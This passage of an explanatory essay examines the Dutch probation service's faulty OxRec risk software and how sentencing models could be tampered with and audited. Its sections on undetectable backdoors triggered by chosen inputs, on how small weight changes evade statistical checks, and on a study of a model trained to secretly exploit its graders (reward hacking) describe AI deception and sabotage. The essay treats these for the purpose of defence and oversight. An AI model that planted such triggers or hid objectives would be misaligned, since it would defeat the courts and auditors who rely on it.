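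His result and the inspectorate's may be closer than they look. For general reoffending, the inspectorate found that the software underestimated the risk for 75% of the combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and overestimated it for the rest by an average of 6.2. If the two kinds of error offset each other, the average score was only about 2.1 points too low:

(0.75 × −4.9) + (0.25 × 6.2) = −2.1

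The typical error was still more than 5 points, either too high or too low. If Fazel's 1 percent is also an average in which high and low errors cancel, it is good evidence that OxRec did not make risk scores far too low across the whole country, but an individual defendant's score could still be 10 points too high. Fazel helped to develop OxRec and so has an interest in defending it, though his point about realistic populations is a good one.

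He also rejected the criticism that OxRec relied on old Swedish data, because his team had adapted it for the Netherlands. The developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people, found that it predicted far too much reoffending, and lowered everyone's scores in the same way. This corrected the overall level, but the relative weights of age, drug misuse and the other factors still came from the data on Swedish prisoners.

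### What nobody investigated

The inspectorate didn't investigate which real people had received the wrong label, how far the scores had influenced probation officers' advice, or what prosecutors and courts had done with that advice. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a note that officials wrote for the state secretary, gives pre-trial detention and the choice of penalty as examples of decisions that the advice influences. In ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, a spokeswoman for the Dutch judiciary said that judges weigh all the facts and that the advice is only one of them.

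The government says that nobody can now tell whether officers would have given different advice with correct scores, because their judgment can't be reconstructed. This seems right, but if the service has kept the thirteen answers for each person, it could still recalculate every past score correctly and identify the wrong labels. It probably has many of these answers, since the inspectorate thought the data collected since 2018 could have been used to retrain OxRec. The inspectorate also found 97 published judgments that mentioned OxRec's estimates, and these would be a good place to start.

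Official reassurances don't mean much without such a search. In another exchange, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary answered that there were no known cases of people who had demonstrably and wrongly received heavier punishments because of algorithmic estimates, but nobody had checked the individual cases. Jessica Westerik, the director of the main probation organisation, was more careful. She couldn't rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

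The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its report. The inspectorate had told the service and the ministry about its first findings in the middle of 2025, so officers kept using OxRec for about seven months after their managers knew it was faulty. The state secretary said that stopping would affect the daily work of many officers and that the service needed time to arrange a safe alternative. Officers now assess risk using a structured questionnaire and their professional judgment, with review by a colleague. They no longer receive a faulty score, but they have also lost a figure they could compare with their own estimates.

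The service plans to check all the software before using OxRec again, and the government promised parliament an update in the autumn of 2026. The official Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, was last changed four days after the pause. It lists the tool as "in development", describes the weights as scientifically based and doesn't mention the faults.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

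Publishing the formula did little to reveal the mistakes in the software, because hardly anyone compared the two. The developers had tested the formula on Dutch data before the service adopted it, but the service then built its own version and ran too few tests to catch the mistakes. The software therefore benefited from the published formula's good reputation, even though it calculated something else. No person or committee was responsible for the algorithms across the three organisations that make up the service, and nobody tested OxRec's accuracy again after 2018.

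Probation officers were badly placed to notice errors or tampering. They entered the answers and received the percentages and labels, but the software didn't show them the weights, so they couldn't see what had raised or lowered a score. A score of 36% would seem as plausible to them as one of 41%. Officers often don't find out whether the people they assess reoffend. An officer who disagreed with a score could depart from it if she gave reasons, but she had been taught that her own judgment was no better than tossing a coin, so she might easily have concluded that she was wrong.

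OxRec's limited accuracy also made software errors harder to notice. In the Dutch test its AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden and "limited" on the inspectorate's scale. Even if the software had worked perfectly, many people with low scores would have reoffended and many with high scores would not, so an officer who heard of a surprising outcome would have had no reason to suspect the software.

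Outside critics examined what had been published. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, a risk he could infer from the published list of facts. The same publication gave him no way to discover that the service's software had swapped two formulas.

Defence lawyers may have had the best chance of catching the faults. Their clients' reports gave the OxRec percentages, and the formula was in an open scientific journal. A lawyer who used it to recalculate a client's score would usually have got a different number. But she would have needed some skill with statistics and a reason to doubt a score that looked ordinary. She might also have attributed the difference to the Dutch adaptations, since eleven of the thirteen facts had different definitions in the Netherlands.

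### How a changed weight looks in one case

A deliberate change could be much smaller than the faults in OxRec. Suppose somebody raises the drug weight in the invented formula from 0.5 to 0.6. The defendant's total becomes:

z = −1.5 + 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.05

His probability rises from 48.8% to 51.2%, and his label changes from "medium" to "high". As with the wrong weight for convictions, every fact in his file would still be correct, so neither he nor the judge would notice anything wrong.

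For most people, the change would make no visible difference. It raises scores only for people who misuse drugs, and by at most 2.5 percentage points. Of these people, only those with a correct score just below a cut-off, between about 47.5% and 50% or between about 28% and 30%, would get a different label. A tester who tried a dozen typical cases and looked only at the labels could easily miss the change.

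### Fifty altered scores among 44,000

Agency-wide statistics can hide a change even better. Suppose an agency produces 44,000 scores a year and rates 30% of people, or 13,200, as high-risk. If someone changes 50 scores a year from "medium" to "high", the high-risk total rises to 13,250 and the rate to 30.11%.

The rate would vary by more than that if nobody had touched anything, because different people come before the courts each year. The usual size of this chance variation, which statisticians call the standard deviation, is:

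√(0.3 × 0.7 / 44,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

The tampering moved the rate by only half as much. An auditor comparing this year with last year would have to allow for chance variation in both years, so about 270 scores would have to be altered before the difference was statistically significant by the usual standard. Rates also change for other reasons, such as a new policing policy, so in practice the number might have to be higher.

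Tracking who reoffends would not help much to detect the tampering either. Suppose 60% of people correctly rated "high" reoffend, compared with 40% of the 50 people whose scores were altered. The reoffending rate in the high band would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, while its chance variation is about 0.43 points. A validation study could therefore correctly report no detectable change in the model's calibration.

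The 50 altered scores would be much easier to spot if they all came from one small court. If that court normally received 500 scores a year and 150 of them were "high", the tampering would raise its rate from 30% to 40%, a change nearly five times the variation expected by chance. Someone could avoid this by spreading the changes across the country.

All these comparisons need data from before the change. OxRec's faults were far larger than 50 altered scores, but they were present from the first day, so they caused no sudden jump in the figures. If somebody tampered with a tool before its launch, these comparisons would not reveal it either.

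Tampering with a language model is harder still to notice because its answers already vary, as Suttle and Lillis found even with the large commercial models. If an altered model gave one defendant four years instead of three, a reviewer might reasonably attribute the extra year to ordinary variation.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by the model's maker. It can be harder to find than the faults and changes described so far, all of which someone could have found by looking in the right place. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a model a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find, and that for some kinds of model even a full inspection of the weights won't reveal it.

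The assumptions are that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. Nobody has proved them, but most experts believe them, and much of online banking's security depends on similar assumptions.

A good test record can't prove to a court that a model's maker was honest. A defence expert could run the model on ten thousand cases and might still miss a backdoor. For some models, the expert couldn't rule one out even with access to the weights, so the court would still depend partly on the people who trained the model.

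But the theorem shows only what a dishonest trainer could do. It isn't evidence that any model used by a court has a backdoor, and the result about inspecting the weights covers particular kinds of model, not the large language models that judges might use. Some tampering can still be detected. If an insider changes a weight in a published formula, anyone can find the change by comparing the altered formula with the published one.

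Simple risk scores are largely safe from this kind of concealment. The inspectorate could test every possible combination of answers to OxRec, so any hidden exception in the software would have shown up as a difference from the published formula. A language model can't be checked this way because there are too many possible case files to test.

To use a backdoor, someone would also have to get the chosen input into a particular case. This would be hard with a formula that takes only age and convictions from official records, but easier with a model that reads whole documents, because the parties write many of them. "Undetectable" means only that examining the model would not reveal the backdoor. Investigators could still learn about it from a witness or the developer's messages, and if they had a clean copy of the model, they could run the affected case through it and might get a different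 answer.

### Whether anyone has tampered with a sentencing tool

Nobody appears to have documented a case of deliberate tampering with a risk score or a language model used in sentencing. This is only slightly reassuring, because large errors in OxRec affected scores across the Netherlands for seven years without anyone noticing, even though the formula was public. A few dozen deliberate changes to a secret tool would be much harder to find.

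Such tampering is probably rare, because few people have both the access and a motive to change the model. An official who wants a harsher sentence for one defendant can write a more damning report or argue against a low score without access to the software. Changing the model makes more sense for someone who wants to affect many cases anonymously, such as a vendor whose contract depends on its results.

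Even if an agency found a wrong weight, it might not be able to tell whether the cause was tampering or a mistake. The Dutch inspectorate could date OxRec's faults to 2018 because the probation service had kept the tool's design documents and a history of changes to its code. Without such a history, investigators might never learn when a weight changed or who changed it.

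## Checks that can reveal tampering

Auditors who look for tampering need to check both whether the model that produced a score was the one the agency approved and whether the approved model was sound. A tool can pass one check and fail the other. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports no faults in the Dutch probation service's software for Static-99R, Stable-2007 and Acute-2007, three instruments for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. But nobody had validated Stable-2007 or Acute-2007 on Dutch offenders, and the Dutch study of Static-99R used data from 1995 to 2002 and didn't examine calibration. OxRec's formula had been tested, but its software was faulty.

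Which check can reveal tampering depends on when the tampering happened. If an insider changes a weight after approval, comparing the running model with the approved one can reveal the change. If the vendor altered the training data or planted a backdoor before approval, the two models will match, so auditors have to examine the approved model itself.

### Recomputing a score from its record

Recomputation means running a recorded case again through an independent copy of the approved model and comparing the results. For a risk formula, it could work like this:

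1. When the software produces a score, it records the answers entered, the model version, the settings, the time and the result.
2. It immediately sends a copy of the record to somebody outside the agency, such as the court.
3. An auditor later picks cases that the agency could not have predicted.
4. The auditor runs the recorded answers through an independent copy of the formula.
5. The auditor compares the new percentage with the one in the record and the one in the judge's report.
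6. The auditor compares the recorded answers with the original documents.

If someone has raised the drug weight in the invented formula from 0.5 to 0.6, the invented defendant's record shows 51.2%, but the auditor's copy of the formula gives 48.8%. Comparing percentages reveals the change for everyone who misuses drugs, even if their label stays the same. If 40% of people misuse drugs, a random sample of 12 cases has a 99.8% chance of including at least one person who does.

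The original documents matter because the agency's software and the auditor's copy give the same score when both receive the same false input. If a clerk had entered a fifth conviction, both would give 53.7%, and only the court's own list of convictions would show the mistake.

Recomputation also fails if someone alters the records. Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that logs are ordinary files, which intruders often rewrite to hide what they did. The court's copy makes this harder, because an insider would have to change that copy too.

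The reference copy can also be compromised. An auditor who copied the agency's software after the drug weight changed would get 51.2% again. It's safer for somebody outside the agency to write a new program from the published formula. The Dutch inspectors did this for OxRec, using the developers' published studies. But they ran no real cases, so their simulation could not have revealed a false answer or an edited report.

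Even a perfect rewrite of the software may not reveal a change in what an answer means. OxRec's developers counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, but the Dutch service also counts volunteering and caring for children. The software can therefore apply the correct weight for "employed" to someone the developers would have counted as unemployed.

### How many cases to check

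An auditor can recompute all 44,000 of a year's formula scores on an ordinary computer, so there is no need to sample them. But comparing the answers with original documents takes people's time, so auditors would normally do that for only a sample.

Suppose someone has altered 50 of the 44,000 records, and the auditor checks 1,000 at random. Each altered record has a 2.3% chance of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is:

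1 − (1 − 1,000/44,000)^50 ≈ 0.68, or 68%

To raise this to 95%, the auditor would have to check about 2,600 records. At half an hour each, that is 1,300 hours of work.

The auditor can save time by guessing what the tamperer wanted. If all 50 changes moved people from "medium" to "high", the altered records are among the 13,250 people rated "high". Checking 1,000 of those gives a 98% chance of finding at least one altered record, and checking about 770 gives a 95% chance. But an auditor who checked only high ratings would miss scores that an official had taken bribes to lower.

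Even if 1,000 random checks find no altered records, the year's total could still include about 130, because a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

### Version histories and fingerprints

A version control system, like the one that helped the Dutch inspectors date OxRec's faults, records every change to a program, including when someone made it and from which account. But people reading the changes can miss a malicious one. Kroll and colleagues mention a contest in which programmers write code that looks harmless but secretly does something malicious, such as miscounting votes.

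A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and with modern methods nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A court could publish the fingerprint of the approved model, and an auditor could later check that the file on the agency's computer has the same one. This check works equally well for small models and models with billions of weights.

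A matching fingerprint shows that the approved file is present, but not that it produced the score. Somebody could leave that file in place and make the software read its weights from a different one. The fingerprint also covers only the files used to compute it. If the cut-offs are in a separate settings file, an official could lower the cut-off for "high" without changing the model's fingerprint. For a language model, the fingerprinted files should include any standing instructions that the software adds before the case documents.

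### Proving that a secret rule was applied

Publishing the formula makes these checks easier, but vendors often refuse to do so. Kroll and colleagues propose a way for an agency to keep its rule secret and still prove that it fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect and applied the same rule to everyone.

The agency first makes a cryptographic commitment by combining the formula with a long random number and publishing a fingerprint calculated from the two, perhaps in a newspaper or official gazette. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the formula by trying likely weights and comparing fingerprints. If a court later orders the agency to reveal the formula and the random number, anyone can check that they match the published fingerprint, so the agency can't substitute a more respectable formula. The agency could claim to have lost the random number, but Kroll and colleagues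 suggest that the court could then assume the worst.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the agency show that a statement is true without revealing why. In a common illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which colour each one is. Proofs about software also use random challenges that someone cheating is very unlikely to pass.

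In the scheme Kroll and colleagues describe, the agency commits separately to the rule, the facts about a person and the result. It then proves that applying the rule to those facts gives that result. It can also prove properties of the rule, such as that a person's score would have been the same if their gender were different. If gender made no difference to Eric Loomis's COMPAS score, the company could have proved that without publishing the formula.

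A proof of this kind can't show that the rule is lawful or sensible, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. If the agency commits to a formula with the wrong drug weight, every score computed with that formula will still pass. The proof also doesn't show that the facts the agency committed to are true. If the formula is published, the defence can recompute the score, so the proof adds little unless someone's data must stay private.

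Two related proposals address secret government records. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions and prove that their behaviour matches them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes secret records that nobody can back-date and the public can audit, even when the rules are also secret. Preventing back-dating would be useful for risk scores because it would stop an insider from quietly replacing last year's record.

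### How large a model these proofs can handle

Proving a calculation with thirteen answers is a small task, but a language model carries out billions of operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports proving the output of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Times vary a lot with the method and equipment. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger version, using ordinary processors and only 16 tokens of text.

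*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. The paper's own method is far faster, but each proof covers only a path through the network and includes the weights on that path.

Solberg (2026), *Sable*, proved every step of a 32-billion-parameter model's output on a single graphics processor. The proof took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens (roughly 12,000 words). At the paper's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proofs for 44,000 cases of that length would cost about $2,800. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, and an agency with 44,000 cases a year would produce that many in under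 six months.

The largest model in this work has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. According to Solberg, the AI company Anthropic proved the model's output with FlashProve, a system that keeps the weights hidden. Each proof covered 1,024 tokens, much less than a typical case file, and by default checked a single token of the answer.

These systems also require changes to the model. Solberg replaced the model's decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and on a test text the new version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two related models did nearly as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. Still, a court would need to approve and test the version it actually ran.

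In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem by leaving the model unchanged and proving random samples of its calculations. The system is mainly meant to stop companies from secretly substituting a cheaper model. By default, it can accept an answer even if just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule, and Song says it does not protect against small changes to the output. This makes it unsuitable as a court's only safeguard, because someone tampering with a prison sentence may only need to change "three years" to "four years".

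### Rerunning a language model

A language model can give a different answer when it is rerun, even if nobody has tampered with it. Models often choose words partly at random, but the agency can reproduce those choices by recording the seed, the starting number the software uses to generate them. The seed may not be enough. Solberg notes that results can also change with the software's calculation routines and the number of requests it processes together, and one different word can change everything after it. An auditor who wants an exact match therefore needs the same model, text and setup.

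Even rerunning every case may not reveal tampering if the model doesn't always give the same sentence for the same case. Suppose honest reruns give a different sentence in 10% of cases, near the top of the range that Suttle and Lillis found for large commercial models. If an auditor reran all 44,000 cases, about 4,400 would not match, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 63 either way. Fifty altered sentences would add only about 45 mismatches, which is within that variation. A formula gives the same result every time, so the same check would reveal all 50.

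Randomness also creates an opportunity to cheat. Kroll and colleagues warn that an official could run a program repeatedly and keep the result he prefers. A clerk could ask for a sentence ten times and save only the run that gave four years, and the record of that run would be genuine. To prevent this, the software could calculate the random seed from the case number, a number the defendant chooses, and a number the agency committed to in advance. The clerk could still try rewording the request, so the software would have to record every request.

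If the court uses a vendor's model over the internet, it usually can't rerun anything. As Song points out, rerunning requires the weights, the full text and the seed, which customers of closed models don't have. The vendor may also have replaced the approved version by the time a defendant appeals. Special hardware can certify which program ran, but the court then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. It is simpler to use a model with public weights and keep a copy of every version used. If the court prefers a closed model, its contract should require the vendor to preserve each version and treat every update as a new model that needs approval.

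### Whether the approved model was sound

Validation on local data is the usual way to find out whether a model predicts well. The Dutch inspectorate recommended validating regularly on people like those the service assesses, and rechecking the software after every change. Researchers should use the scores that the software produced at the time, not recalculate them from the published formula. A study of OxRec that recalculated the scores could have found them reasonably accurate while officers were receiving different ones. Even a good validation study would probably miss 50 altered scores.

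Auditors can also inspect the training data. Suppose a vendor recorded the wrong outcome for 1% of past offenders to change the model's weights. An auditor who compared 300 random cases with court records would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong outcome. The auditor would need to get those records from the courts, because a vendor that altered the data could also supply false documents.

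Independent retraining, in which a second team fits the weights again from the same data, is a strong check on a simple formula. An ordinary logistic regression normally has only one best set of weights, so an honest team should get the same numbers apart from rounding. If the vendor's drug weight is 0.6 and the second team gets 0.5, the vendor has to explain why. But if someone altered the data before either team used it, both will get the same wrong weights.

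Retraining a large language model would cost far too much for most courts, and two honest attempts would normally produce different weights. A vendor might instead be able to prove that it followed its stated training procedure. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests zero-knowledge proofs of training on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge. Such a proof would help rule out some kinds of tampering, but it would not show that the training data was fair.

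A second model from another supplier can help identify suspicious cases. It's unlikely to contain the same backdoor, so the two models might give very different answers to a document with a hidden trigger. But models that haven't been tampered with also disagree. At the 17% rate that Marx and colleagues found between two similarly accurate formulas, two such models would disagree about 7,480 of 44,000 people, and 50 altered scores would not stand out. The second model is therefore more useful for choosing files for a person to read than for proving tampering. It's even less useful if both suppliers built their products on the same language model.

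Auditors have also begun to look for hidden objectives, aims that a model pursues without disclosing them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that graded its answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this aim. Three teams found it, and the team that did not was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

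This is encouraging, but the hidden aim affected many of the model's answers. A backdoor triggered only by one unusual phrase in a case file would probably be harder to find. Kroll and colleagues explain that testing reveals little about untested inputs, even those that differ only slightly from tested ones.

The table shows how these checks apply to a published formula like OxRec and to a language model.

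| Check | What it tests | Thirteen-question formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Whether the approved model ran | Works for every score | Needs the same version, seed and setup |
| Independent rewrite | Whether the approved model ran | Can cover every combination of answers | Not practical |
| Fingerprint | Whether the approved file is in place | Works | Works only if the auditor can reach the file |
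| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the approved model ran | Useful if the formula is secret | Possible for fairly short texts, usually with a modified model |
| Local validation | Whether the model is sound | Works for overall accuracy | Works for predictions, but needs repeating after each update |
| Training data inspection | Whether the model is sound | Practical with a sample | Too much data to check thoroughly, and often secret |
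| Independent retraining | Whether the model is sound | Should reproduce the weights | Too expensive, and honest results differ |
| Second model | Whether the model is sound | Identifies cases to examine | Identifies cases to examine, if the suppliers are truly independent |
| Audit for hidden objectives | Whether the model is sound | Unnecessary, because people can read the weights | Promising with full access |

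### Who should hold the power to check

The defence has the strongest motive to check a score, but it usually sees only one case. It would need a legal right to the recorded answers, the exact result, the model version, and either the formula or supervised access to the model. It would also need enough time before sentencing and money for an expert. Any protective order should let the expert report a fault to the court or a regulator.

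Courts are well placed to hold the second copy of each record and the fingerprints of the approved models, because they are separate from the probation service and the vendor. They would need the power to appoint an expert and to make both organisations hand over their records. It would be unwise to leave courts to audit the language models their own judges use, because a serious fault could cast doubt on many of their past sentences.

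An inspectorate can examine all the cases together, so it is the natural body to do routine recomputation and validation. The Dutch inspectorate analysed OxRec's source code and design documents, obtained figures on its use and interviewed staff. But this was its first investigation of algorithms, and it came seven years after the service adopted the tool. The inspectorate considered it logical to pause OxRec if the service could not fix the faults quickly. It didn't formally recommend this, noting the service's view that a pause would seriously disrupt its work.

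The law could require inspections before a tool's launch and at fixed intervals afterwards, and let the inspectorate suspend a faulty tool. Before suspending a tool, the inspectorate should have to consider what officials would use instead, since their unaided judgment could be worse than a slightly wrong score.

Few inspectorates are likely to have the expertise to examine a language model's weights, so they will probably need outside auditors. The inspectorate or court should appoint the auditor, because a vendor that chooses and pays its own can favour one that asks few difficult questions. The hidden-objective experiment suggests that the auditor would need a legal right of access to the weights and training data. The auditor would also need a legal right to publish its findings without the vendor's approval.

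All of these checks depend on records that the agency might never have kept. The EU's AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems, but the Dutch inspectorate's interpretation is that most of its requirements won't apply to OxRec until 2030. Until then, national law could require agencies to keep the inputs, model version and output for every score for at least as long as the person is serving the sentence or can still appeal.
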